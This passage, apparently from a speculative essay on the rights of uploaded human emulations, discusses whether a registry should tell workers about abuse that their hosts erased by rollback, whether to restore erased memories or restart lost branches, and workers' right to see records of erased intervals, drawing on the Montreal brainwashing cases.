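The case for telling the worker about the abuse is strongest while the host still controls the worker, who cannot decide whether to stay without knowing what the host did. Without knowing this, the worker also cannot sue or say what should happen to a saved branch. If nobody told the worker, police, lawyers and jurors would know more about the worker's life than the worker does, and the worker might find out from the news.

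Asking an abused emulation whether it wants to know reveals that there is something to know. It would be better for the registry to ask every emulation in advance, during a routine call, whether it would want to hear about erased abuse and from whom. If an emulation has not answered, the registry should tell it about the abuse. An emulation that preferred not to know could still be told that it needed to change hosts, and prosecutors could bring the case without its help.

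The registry could also offer emulations an option that humans lack, which is to save a snapshot, tell the worker everything, and restore the snapshot if the worker later wished it had not been told. But the restored worker would be just as curious as before and would probably ask again. The registry could show it a signed note saying that it had already asked once and had chosen to forget, which some people would find reassuring and others unbearable.

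### Whether to give the memory back

The worker could learn what happened from a written summary or the recording of what it saw, without remembering it. Editing the ten hours into its brain would give it the fear as well, if anybody learned how to make such an edit.

There is little reason to add memories of torture to a worker's mind. Doing so would traumatise a healthy mind, and it would not help the prosecution, because the defence could say that the editor had invented the memories. Some victims might still want it, perhaps because they felt they had abandoned the branch that suffered. The law could allow it after the trial, at the worker's own request and with a snapshot saved first, but no court should order it.

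Other erased memories are worth much more. A host that rolled a worker back by two years may have erased friendships, skills and finished work along with the abuse. If the registry holds the later state, it could restart that branch, which remembers the erased period. The registry should not replace the present worker with the restarted one, because that would be another rollback without consent. Both workers would then have to go on living, and the host should pay for both.

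For most victims, access to the records will matter more than any edit. Julie Tanny, one of the lead plaintiffs in Montreal, says that most of her father's life vanished after his treatment. No court can return it. Steel at least obtained her mother's file, more than fifty years after the treatment, through a law on access to government information. Emulations should have the same right to see any records of their erased intervals, whoever holds them, and a host should not be able to refuse by calling the records its property.
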